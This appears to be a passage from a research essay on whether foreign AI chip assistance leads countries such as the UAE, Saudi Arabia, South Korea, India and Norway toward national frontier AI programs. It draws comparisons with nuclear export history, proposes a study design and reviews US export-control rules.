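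The first K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. MBZUAI then built its own base model. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) reports that this model outperforms Qwen2.5-72B and approaches Qwen3-235B, a stronger open model that was already about eight months old. According to the Emirati state news agency, the next K2 Think used MBZUAI's base model, and the university called that version the first "fully sovereign" one (WAM, *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition*, 2026). Cerebras, an American chip company, still helped make it, and some of its science questions came from Nemotron, an Nvidia dataset.

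K2 Horizon, released in September 2026, is the most ambitious of the series. It has six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) says the university is releasing their weights, code and training data. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave the largest model a score of 47, 30 points more than its predecessor.

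K2 Horizon's training run was probably small by frontier standards, despite the 30-point gain. The largest K2 Horizon model uses 23 billion of its weights for any one token, so training takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. To reach a tenth of Grok 4's total, it would have needed about 360 trillion training tokens, 24 times as many as Apertus used. K2 Horizon therefore fails the test that Falcon-180B passed, unless its later stages of training were enormous.

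This fits poorly with the idea that assistance raises ambitions, though it is too early to judge Stargate's effect. Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the first chips had arrived. By August, two 100-megawatt buildings had been enclosed and equipment was being installed, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). After Iranian strikes on two Amazon data centers in March, the Emirates was also reworking the campus into several smaller sites. Large training runs work best with chips close together, so splitting up the campus would make it less useful for a frontier model.

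The Emirates have also found other uses for AI. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that on 2 November the state oil company ADNOC agreed to run its planning on OpenAI's platform, with G42 as a partner. G42 therefore earns money from hosting and selling foreign models as well as from helping to make Emirati ones. Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, told a conference in January that a few models would dominate worldwide. He also wanted the Emirates to supply models to countries that could not build them, which would not require matching OpenAI.

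### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi state had a model before the big chip deals, but it was far from the frontier. The government's data and AI authority described the model, ALLaM, in a 2024 paper. It built the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic and English text. It also trained another 7-billion-weight version from scratch on 5.2 trillion tokens, which used about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in the summer of 2024, used more than 150 times as many.

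Here, too, foreign help came before the domestic model, if downloaded weights count as help. But Meta released Llama 2 to almost everyone, and few of the countries that could download it built anything like ALLaM. The weights explain how Saudi Arabia could get a large model cheaply much better than they explain why it wanted one.

Saudi Arabia's ambition increased most in May 2025, the same month as its main foreign deals. According to CSET, Humain launched that month, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by the crown prince. Its mission was to make Saudi Arabia a global leader in AI, from data centers to its own language models, and it hoped to handle 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030. Also that month, it announced an investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon and the purchase of 18,000 Nvidia chips.

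Saudi Arabia created its AI company and signed the company's supply contracts in the same month, May 2025, so the order of the announcements is weak evidence of whether ambition or assistance came first. The Saudi leadership may have decided to become an AI power and then approached vendors, or the vendors' offers may have shaped the company from the start. Only internal documents from before that month could settle the question.

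Humain's target of handling 7 percent of the world's AI workloads is also mostly about volume, since a company can do that by running other people's models. The Nvidia chips, which Humain would own and use for national models, matter more for a frontier program. In August 2025, Humain put a version of ALLaM with 34 billion weights into a chatbot, well before a model could have been trained on a cluster the size of the planned Nvidia one. How Humain uses the chips once they are running will be better evidence than its announcements so far.

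### South Korea

Of the five countries, only South Korea is known to have moved from national models to a funded frontier program, and it did so after importing large numbers of American chips. Its history is the best available support for the idea that assistance leads to frontier programs, although the dates also suggest other causes.

Korean companies were building models early. Naver, the country's main search company, announced HyperCLOVA, with 204 billion weights, in 2021. The state's own effort began with money for chips. *First batch of Nvidia GPUs arrive in Korea* (Kwen, 2025) reports that a supplementary budget in May 2025 included 1.46 trillion won, about $1 billion, which paid for 13,000 Nvidia chips. The model competition followed in June and aimed for at least 95 percent of the leading models' performance, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government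 questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

In August the government chose five teams. *Large GPU shipment expected to boost Korea's AI* (Park, 2025) puts the country's stock of such chips at only about 2,000 at the end of 2023, so the teams had good reason to want more. On 31 October Nvidia pledged 50,000 chips each to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the government, and 60,000 to Naver's cloud company. *Korea secures 260,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to power national AI expansion* (Lee, 2025) reports that Nvidia would also join the model project. By then the project already had a target, a budget and teams.

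The organizers required models to be trained from scratch, and in January 2026 they dropped Naver, which had been a favorite. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* says that Naver had fine-tuned existing foreign models, while KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển* says only that it had used part of an Alibaba model. Naver remained in Nvidia's supply plan, so the largest allocation of chips went to a company outside the national project.

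SK Telecom's model in that round, A.X K1, had 519 billion weights, the most of any Korean model according to the company. *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that Upstage's model had about 100 billion. By August, Artificial Analysis had scored the remaining teams' newer models at 37 (Upstage), 35 (SK Telecom) and 31 (LG). The judges eliminated the start-up Motif although it scored 47, the same as K2 Horizon a week later. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) describes Motif's objection.

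South Korea's 95 percent target shows that it had a frontier ambition in 2025, but it did not commit enough resources for a frontier program. Each of the two eventual winners was to receive 1,000 chips for all of 2027. Even if these were as fast as Nvidia's GB300 and ran at 40 percent of their top speed all year, each winner would get about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 6 percent of the total used to train Grok 4.

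The program came a year later. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung says the turning point was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026 and which widened the gap between Korean models and the best. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*, the ministry consulted about ten experts from major AI companies in May and June, who reportedly agreed that the country needed investment on an entirely different scale. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon proposed a separate frontier program in July, and the September budget proposal included 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for it.

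The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) reports that the state would take equity in the project and that companies would have to match the state's investment. Most of the public money, around 3.9 trillion won, was for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. That is about $285,000 a chip, six to ten times the price per chip of the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier. The price may include servers and networking, or the ministry may be counting each package of several processors as one chip, in which case the cluster would be more powerful than the count of 10,000 implies.

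At the speed of a GB300, 10,000 chips could do about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days, and a newer chip should be faster. That is a sixth of Grok 4's total, enough to pass the one-tenth test against the largest run known in mid-2026. The program would fail the test if the largest runs had secretly kept growing fivefold a year. Its goal is also ambiguous. The Korea Times describes a model able to compete with leading Chinese open models, which are somewhat behind the best closed ones, while a Reuters report in The Standard, *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*, mentions "leading performance". On balance, it qualifies as a small frontier program.

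The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) does not name the frontier program, but it lists 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) reports that the September proposal had 3.85 trillion won for chips, 800 billion for data and 25 billion for frontier AI talent, a total of 4.675 trillion. The Assembly therefore probably funded the program almost in full. The program began on 2 December by the definition used here, thirteen months after Nvidia's pledge.

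The imported chips certainly helped the teams get this far. Soha's *Nvidia giữ cam kết cung cấp 260.000 GPU cho Hàn Quốc* (2026) reports that by November 2026, South Korea's government had received about 21,000 of the 35,000 chips it was buying directly, counted as equivalents of one Nvidia model. The Korea Herald's *Korea begins rollout of 10,000 Nvidia GPUs under 260,000-unit plan* reports that the government had reserved 6,120 of its early chips for national projects that included the model competition. Ryu said that a year earlier the country had been severely short of chips and few companies were trying to build their own models.

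The companies in the competition then supported a larger program. Ryu said that when the ministry consulted them, they said competing at the frontier would require an approach like the new program. An industry official told Nam that any frontier project should be linked to the existing one "by any means", because companies had already committed so much to it. Organizations with state-supplied chips were asking for the next stage of funding, much as India's nuclear scientists had.

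But it is unclear who proposed the program first, since the companies' reported advice came in reply to the ministry's questions. The state had also given the companies a stake in the program by paying for the chips and organizing the competition, both before Nvidia's pledge. The foreign supplier mainly provided the means, because the companies would have had the same reasons to ask for more if the state had bought the same number of chips from a Korean manufacturer.

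The other cause was the improvement in foreign models. Mythos gave people in Seoul who already wanted a larger program a reason that politicians found convincing, much as China's 1964 nuclear test did in India. Bae wanted a Korean frontier model so that Korea would not become subordinate to other countries, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model* (2026). A government could have that fear whether or not it had bought any chips, but acting on it would be much harder without a supplier, as over 80 percent of the planned public investment is for Nvidia hardware.

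### India

India's government decided to support national models before it assembled the chips for them. It approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.2 billion, and the plan included Indian foundation models from the beginning. According to *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026), several private providers contribute chips to a common pool, and the government subsidizes the chips and decides who may use them. The government also funds model developers, including the start-up Sarvam AI and BharatGen, a program for Indian-language models.

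Nearly all of the pool's chips are American-designed, but no American vendor runs the pool. An Indian committee can favor teams that want to train models over teams that want to run chatbots, so the pool is likely to produce advocates for larger models.

The first notable models relied on foreign weights. In December 2023, before the mission began, Sarvam released OpenHathi, which adapted a small version of Llama 2 to Hindi. In May 2025 it released another model, based on one of Mistral's. By then the government had chosen Sarvam to build a model from scratch and promised it the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months.

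At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sarvam presented two such models, with 30 billion and 105 billion weights. It reportedly trained the larger one on about 12 trillion tokens. Even if all 4,096 chips ran for six months at 40 percent of their top speed, they would do about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 5 percent of the total for Grok 4, a frontier model. Sarvam probably used much less than that on either model.

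In two years, India moved from adapting foreign models to training its own, and subsidized access to imported chips made that training possible. This is good evidence that assistance builds training expertise when local researchers control the computing. It is weaker evidence that assistance creates the desire to build domestic AI, because the government had already set its aim. According to Chavez, Indian officials say clearly that the programs are meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI infrastructure.

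The biggest foreign investments in Indian data centers came even later. Google announced a $15 billion AI center in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, too late to have caused the mission. A center that serves Google's customers would also give Indian researchers little practice in training models. The most useful thing to find out next is whether Sarvam and BharatGen have since pushed for a frontier-scale training run.

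### Norway

Norway has cheap hydroelectric power and a cold climate, which attract data centers whether or not the government cares about AI models. That makes it a good place to see whether hosting data centers by itself leads a country to build frontier AI.

Norwegian researchers had trained models before the largest project arrived. In early 2024 the University of Oslo released NorMistral, with 7 billion weights. One version started from a Mistral model, and the researchers trained another from scratch on about 260 billion tokens. Training that version from scratch took about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly a two-thousandth of GPT-4's total. The government later asked the National Library to develop Norwegian language models. Both efforts served the Norwegian language, and neither was an attempt to build frontier AI.

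OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a data center near Narvik, in July 2025. Nscale, a British company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, would build it and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. That would be enough computing for a serious attempt at a frontier model, but the chips were for OpenAI and other paying customers, and no Norwegian laboratory had the right to use most of them for a training run.

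If hosting alone created frontier ambitions, Norway should eventually plan a much larger national model, with people from the Narvik project among its supporters. The timeline here ends in 2025, too early to rule this out. Even confirming that Norway had no such plan in December 2026 would be weak evidence, because the data center would barely have begun operating. So far, Norway's case shows only that a country can agree to host a frontier-sized cluster without having a frontier program at the time.

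### The five sequences together

| Country | First aim of a national model | First large foreign assistance | First domestic model | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | By 2022, at TII | Rented Amazon cloud, 2023; Microsoft's stake in G42, 2024 | Noor, 2022 | Smaller training runs after Falcon-180B; K2 Horizon in September 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | By 2024 | Amazon and Nvidia deals, May 2025 | ALLaM, 2024 | Humain launched in the same month as the deals |
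| South Korea | June 2025 (Naver by 2021) | State chip purchase, May 2025; Nvidia's pledge, October 2025 | HyperCLOVA, 2021 | Frontier program funded, December 2026 |
| India | March 2024 | Subsidized foreign chips, from 2025 | OpenHathi, December 2023 | Models from scratch, February 2026; later plans not established |
| Norway | By 2024 | Stargate Norway announced, July 2025 | NorMistral, 2024 | Not established |

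In every row, a domestic model appeared before the largest foreign deal. This is probably partly because vendors look for countries with researchers, money and an interest in AI. But the first model is a low bar, and the third premise requires only that assistance moved countries up from there. India and South Korea moved up, the Emirates seems to have slipped back after Falcon, and Saudi Arabia's plans and orders grew at the same time.

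The models themselves show how far these countries still had to go:

| Model | Weights | Training text | Starting point | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly web | From scratch | Nearly a fifth of GPT-4's computation |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 70 billion | Published in full | From scratch | Close to an open model eight months older |
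| K2 Horizon (2026) | Up to 375 billion | Published in full | Apparently from scratch | Probably far below a tenth of Grok 4's computation |
| ALLaM (2024) | 7 to 70 billion | Arabic and English | Mostly Llama 2 | From-scratch version: under 1% of Llama 3.1's computation |
| A.X K1 (2026) | 519 billion | Five languages, including Korean and English | From scratch, under the competition's rules | Successor scored 35 in August 2026, 12 points below Motif |
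| Sarvam's larger model (2026) | 105 billion | Reportedly about 12 trillion tokens | From scratch | At most 5% of Grok 4's computation |
| NorMistral (2024) | 7 billion | Mostly Norwegian | Mistral; one version from scratch | From-scratch version: under 0.1% of GPT-4's computation |

The nuclear cases suggested four kinds of evidence to look for, and the five countries have them to very different degrees:

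| Sign | UAE | Saudi Arabia | South Korea | India | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trained through the assistance | Weak | Unknown | Weak | Some | Unknown |
| National models use supplied equipment | Strong for Falcon, unknown for Stargate | Planned | Strong | Strong | Not at Narvik |
| A constituency asks for more | Mixed | Possible | Some | Possible | None known |
| Peaceful cover | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |

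Equipment has the strongest scores, which is unsurprising because one company makes most of the world's AI chips. Training a Korean or Indian model on American hardware is no more remarkable than flying Boeings at an airline in either country. Almost any AI program will meet the criterion of using supplied equipment, which South Africa's enrichment plant did not meet.

The evidence on whether the equipment deals trained people is limited. MBZUAI's model institute has laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi, and Upstage planned to recruit scholars from Stanford and New York University. Both sought people who had learned their skills elsewhere, which suggests that the deals did not train them. India scores higher because Sarvam went from adapting models to training them while using the subsidized chips.

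None of these governments used another purpose as cover for building frontier AI, because none needed to. South Korea, for example, put its frontier program in a public budget and named the chips it wanted to buy. Anyone tracing how such a program began will have to rely on budgets, tenders and testimony from people involved in the decisions.

### What five chosen countries can show

A few cases can refute a sweeping claim. South Korea disproves the idea that countries want national models only after vendors have sold them chips, and Falcon disproves the idea that a country needs its own cluster to come near the frontier. Cases can also show that a mechanism is possible. The Korean companies that received state chips and then favored a larger program are one example, even though their government had asked for their opinion.

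We cannot learn from these five countries how often assistance leads to a program. All of them have received foreign assistance or agreed to host it, so we have no unaided country to compare them with. Observers also noticed four of the five partly because their governments wanted AI models. Studying only such countries would make assistance and ambition appear together even if neither affected the other. A fair sample would include many countries like Norway, and others that bought chips but made no notable statements about them.

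We also can't tell from the order of events what would have happened without the assistance. South Korea wanted to build frontier AI before Nvidia pledged its chips, but if the chips had never come, the government might have given up, or it might have spent more on Korean chips and arrived at the same program a few years later. To judge which is more likely, we need to compare countries that were in a similar position but received different amounts of help.

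### A larger study

Chavez has the beginnings of a suitable dataset. He counted roughly 40 government-backed sovereign AI projects in about 30 countries in 2024 and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. These projects include both national models and computing infrastructure, which a study would have to separate. Otherwise, a government's purchase of a foreign cluster would count both as receiving assistance and as starting a national project, so the two would be correlated by definition.

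The unit of analysis could be a country in a given quarter. Years are too coarse, since South Korea went from a chip pledge to a frontier AI budget in thirteen months. For each quarter, researchers would record how much computing power had been delivered to organizations under the country's control, and separately record foreign-run data centers, cloud access and joint training. Announcements should not count, because the country may have changed its plans by the time the promised chips arrive. Fuhrmann's count of nuclear agreements had this weakness, and AI deals are even easier to announce than nuclear ones.

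The outcome should have at least three stages: a funded plan to adapt foreign models, a funded plan to train from scratch, and a national frontier program. Whoever dates these plans should not know when the assistance arrived, or they may unconsciously choose dates that fit their expectations. Researchers could then use a hazard model to estimate whether assistance makes a country more likely to reach the next stage. This model treats a country that has not advanced by December 2026 as one that still might, which is appropriate for countries that received chips only recently.

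Nobody could run a useful test on the top rung today. A standard formula gives the number of starts needed to detect an effect reliably:

starts needed ≈ 7.84 / [p(1 − p)(ln h)<sup>2</sup>]

Here p is the share of countries that receive assistance, and h is the factor by which assistance multiplies the hazard. The 7.84 reflects the usual standards of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. If half the countries receive assistance, detecting a doubling of the hazard takes about 65 starts, and detecting a fivefold increase takes about 12. If only a tenth receive it, detecting a doubling takes about 180 starts. These five countries have started at most two frontier programs, South Korea's and, on a generous reading, Falcon.

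(By the same formula, the thirteen nuclear weapons programs in Fuhrmann's data would reliably reveal only an effect of nearly fivefold. His measure was a count of agreements, not a yes-or-no variable, so this is a rough guide.)

The middle rung is more promising. If even half of the projects Chavez counted involve models, several dozen countries may plan to train models from scratch or adapt existing ones, which is enough to detect a large effect and perhaps a moderate one. The result would help show whether assistance builds ambition in general. It would be weaker evidence about frontier programs, because the jump from a $10 million model to a $3 billion one may depend on different things.

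The comparison group should consist of countries that received less assistance but had similar incomes, numbers of AI researchers, security threats and earlier plans. Matching on earlier plans is essential because a study that compared the Emirates with another rich oil exporter, and ignored TII's work before 2024, would attribute to Microsoft's assistance an ambition that Abu Dhabi already had.

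Even closely matched countries may differ in how much their governments privately want their own model. Researchers can check for this by testing whether countries that will sign large deals next year are already more likely to be training models this year. If they are, ambition is attracting the assistance. The Emirates and South Korea suggest that researchers would find this pattern, and they would have to adjust for it before attributing any effect to the deals.

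A better approach uses differences in supply unrelated to the buyer's wishes. Among countries that ordered chips at the same time, some waited longer because of a factory delay or a late grid connection. If the chips matter, the countries that received them first should move up the ladder sooner. The Iranian strikes also created a difference of this kind, though a war changes much else in a country besides its data centers. Export rules affect supply too, but being refused chips may make a government want its own program more, so the method would mix two opposite effects.

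Cheap electricity could serve the same purpose in a study of hosting as the price of oil did in Fuhrmann's study. It attracts foreign data centers to places like Norway, and its availability differs between countries, unlike the price of oil. But it also makes training cheaper for local laboratories, and in the Gulf it coincides with oil wealth that could pay for a frontier model. Researchers would need to account for both, and might do best to compare countries that rely on hydroelectric power.

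Researchers will have to wait years for an answer, whatever method they use. Nvidia's supply plan for South Korea runs to 2030, and India took fourteen years to get from its Canadian reactor to a nuclear explosion. Researchers could publish their definitions and matched groups now, before they know the results, and meanwhile track early signs such as who applies for time on national clusters, where trained staff go next, and which organizations ask for the larger budget. South Korea's ministry planned to choose its lead developer as early as February 2027, and the applications should show whether the companies that gained most from the imported chips want to build the frontier model.

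## Supplier leverage, export conditions and the effect of refusal

South Korea's frontier program needs 10,000 chips from one American company, and the US government could forbid the sale. The fourth premise is that AI assistance still pushes countries toward a national program despite such dependence, monitoring and cost. Cost alone will not stop a rich country, since South Korea found about $3.5 billion for its program. Dependence and monitoring might stop one, but only if the supplier can cut off something whose loss would hurt the buyer soon enough, and the buyer believes that a training run would provoke the cutoff.

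### What a supplier can cut off

If suppliers cut a country off, foreign services would stop first. A cloud company can close an account within hours. Anthropic's customers lost access to its two best models in June 2026 because those models ran on machines the customers did not control.

A cluster that the country owns would keep running. If 5 percent of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster failed each year and nobody would sell replacements, about 81,000 would still work after four years. Networking and cooling parts are a greater worry, because one broken switch can idle many chips, but a careful owner could stockpile spares.

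A frontier program on that cluster would fall behind long before the chips wore out. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s can do about 60 percent of the computation used to train Grok 4. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and no new chips arrive, the cluster could do less than a tenth of the largest run's computation in the same time after about 13 months (ln 6 / ln 5 ≈ 1.1 years). The country could still train respectable models for years, and better algorithms would improve them.

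Cutting off reactor fuel takes effect about as quickly as cutting off new chips but does far more harm, since every hospital and ministry would stay online without new chips. Operators of light water reactors typically replace about a third of the fuel every twelve to twenty-four months. Without a delivery, the reactor runs until the next refueling is due, continues for a while at falling power, and then stops. A country like Taiwan, which expected half its electricity to come from such reactors, could not ignore that risk.

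| Supply cut off | When the country feels it | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud or closed models | Within hours or days | Data and weights it has copied, staff experience |
| Replacement chips | About a year for a frontier program, much longer for ordinary uses | The cluster, the trained staff and any finished models |
| Software updates | Gradually, as faults accumulate | The last version installed |
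| Enriched reactor fuel | At the next refueling or soon after | The reactor, its engineers, and spent fuel containing plutonium |

A supplier's leverage over a national program therefore comes less from the chips in the program's own cluster than from the foreign cloud services and closed models that the rest of the economy uses. This weakens the idea that selling chips keeps buyers compliant. Selling them a service gives the supplier more leverage, as IFP's preference for American-run clouds implies, but the country keeps its skills in either case.

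Suppliers can also become dependent. Winter-Levy describes a worry among advocates of strict controls that a government hosting American data centers could seize them if it thought a major breakthrough was near, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. The seized chips would become outdated like any others, but a company with hundreds of thousands of chips in one country would hesitate to provoke that country's government.

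### Conditions on nuclear exports

Nuclear suppliers learned from a series of failures to attach conditions to their exports. The first was a promise of peaceful use, which was all India gave for the CIRUS reactor. The next was inspection. IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal stored material and leave cameras running between visits. At first, inspections often covered only equipment supplied from abroad, so South Africa could keep its American reactor under safeguards and enrich uranium for bombs in another building. The details below of the 1978 American law, the 2025 Gulf chip licenses, and the British, Argentine and Chinese cases are general background with no named source and should be checked before use.

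The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 closed this gap for American exports. It required countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, including those developed without American help. The rule applied to existing customers after a grace period of about two years. India refused, although its two American-built reactors at Tarapur relied on American fuel. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, and the reactors kept running. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition, which made it harder for a country that refused to find another supplier.

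American officials also tried to talk countries out of making their own nuclear fuel. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, studied attempts in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan in the 1970s and found a mixed record. Washington often put other interests first, and security, prestige and industry usually influenced the countries' decisions more than American diplomacy did. The most important factor was whether their leaders thought that making fuel would endanger a relationship with the United States that they could not do without.

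The American talks with Iran show the difficulty of attaching conditions to nuclear exports. The Shah planned 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power and was expected to buy six to eight American reactors, a sale worth an estimated $6.8 billion. The Ford administration wanted several countries to own any reprocessing plant in Iran. Iranian negotiators rejected this in 1975, and the American ambassador reported that they resented it as a device for international control. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, privately called the idea a "fraud". He thought that if Iran expelled its foreign partners, their governments might stay silent to protect other interests. Washington then offered to buy back the spent fuel, and Iran rejected that too. American officials worried throughout that stricter terms would send the Shah to France or West Germany. Yet his chief negotiator seemed to become more flexible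 after Jimmy Carter campaigned on a tougher policy, according to Cleary. The Shah fell before the two countries signed an agreement, so nobody knows whether the tougher policy would have worked.

In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms, giving up both enrichment and reprocessing. Supporters call this the "Gold Standard". Most countries resist such a clause because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology. The Emirates, however, had no enrichment plant to close and wanted reactors quickly. The agreement shows that a buyer will give up an option it does not much want. This creates a selection effect, because the countries that accept strict terms may be those that were already less interested in enrichment.

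### The AI diffusion rule

The nearest AI counterpart to these conditions was the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes how it divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not buy them. Everyone else fell into a large middle group with limits on quantity:

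- A company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.
- A country could receive 50,000 H100-equivalents in total from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington.
- Approved data center companies could go beyond these caps if they met strict security and reporting standards. The big American cloud companies could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

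The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful models. Companies could send them only to organizations headquartered in the allied group, under strict cybersecurity standards.

No clause barred a middle-group country from training a frontier model. The caps were meant to keep the largest clusters and the most powerful systems in the United States and a few allies. Low enough caps would have had much the same effect as a ban, but at first these would not have been that low. The full allowance of 50,000 H100s, running for 90 days at 40 percent of top speed, could do about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, nearly a third of Grok 4's total. A government that gave all of those chips to one laboratory could have made a serious attempt at a 2025 frontier model. By 2027, with continued fivefold growth in training compute, the same cluster would have been far too small. The 1,700 chips that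 needed no license would have been just short of enough to train Apertus in 90 days.

The rule was never tested. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. India, Israel and other partners had objected to being left out of the favored group, and American companies to losing sales.

### The terms that replaced it

For eighteen months afterward, the United States relied on older license requirements and individual deals. By late 2026, exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300-class chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. With 35,000 chips, either company could do more than half of Grok 4's training computation in 90 days.

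The July 2026 rule on the Emirates lifted only some restrictions. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that sellers still need a license to ship advanced chips there, except to approved buyers. These are Emirati government agencies, eight American companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and, for 270 days, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. The exemption excludes state-owned corporations and organizations that depend on government grants. TII probably counts as an agency, but MBZUAI, a university, may not. In return, the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match its AI purchases with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

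G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, a date that Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) gives without naming the company. To keep it, G42 must either become a "U.S. company" or ask the Commerce Department to approve it again. The deadline gives Washington regular leverage without a public threat. A national frontier program needs an organization under the country's own law, and G42 might no longer be one if it became a U.S. company.

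In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security finally issued a general replacement for the diffusion rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the new rule formally rescinds the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights. The new rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating in these countries are exempt if they report what they do.

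A data center anywhere in the world now needs American permission to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or about twenty other countries. The rule is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the figure from TechCrunch. In 90 days, that many chips could do half a percent of the computation used to train Grok 4. Data centers already over the threshold had 90 days from 19 November to get a license.

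The rule still applies after the chips are sold. If an owner later begins renting them to a Chinese developer, that change also needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must find out who the data center's customers and owners are. If the data center refuses to answer, Holland & Knight say, the exporter will be presumed to know that those customers or owners are restricted.

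It is uncertain whether the office has the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the office had previously advised that selling computing time was not an export, and had supported a bill to change the law. Congress has also considered the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to carry some way of verifying their location, though knowing where a chip is would not reveal what model it was training. The bill's status at the end of 2026 needs checking.

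### The American AI Exports Program

One part of the Commerce Department restricts chip exports while another promotes them. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025, and it now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI". Groups of companies propose packages that combine hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should be American, and no member may be Chinese-owned, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. The chosen groups get diplomatic help, faster license reviews and referrals for federal loans.

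Officials received 78 applications, about three times as many as they had expected (IANS's *US steps up AI, minerals race against China* quotes the assistant secretary in charge). In November 2026 they selected 33 groups led by 19 companies. They also announced a second route, open from 30 November, for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports that these groups need to supply only the parts the deal requires. A government that wanted to train its own model could therefore ask for chips without the American model, and the sellers might still get federal support.

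The program has little money to offer in exchange for concessions. IFP estimated that the two likely federal financing agencies could lend about $305 billion over six years, across all industries. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

### Whether the terms limit a country's own training

None of these published terms forbids recipients from training a frontier model. The exports program's selection criteria concern American interests, export controls and cybersecurity, the Emirati terms concern who receives the chips, and the November rule concerns who uses them. In May 2025 the administration signaled support for frontier training in the Gulf states, according to Chavez, though it has not offered the same support to partners in general. Licenses and government agreements can contain private conditions, so unpublished limits are possible,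 including in Saudi Arabia.

One clause of the November rule comes close to a limit, because it also applies the rule when a customer outside China uses a data center to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. For example, a Brazilian laboratory could train a national model on American chips but might need permission to sell it to Alibaba. The wording that Holland & Knight quote does not make clear whether publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as MBZUAI does, would count as providing it to a Chinese company.

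AI export conditions thus roughly resemble nuclear export conditions before 1978. They apply to particular goods and customers, not to everything a country does with the technology. They are weaker in one respect, because even the early nuclear agreements required peaceful use, which ruled out a bomb, while the AI terms allow countries to build their own frontier AI.

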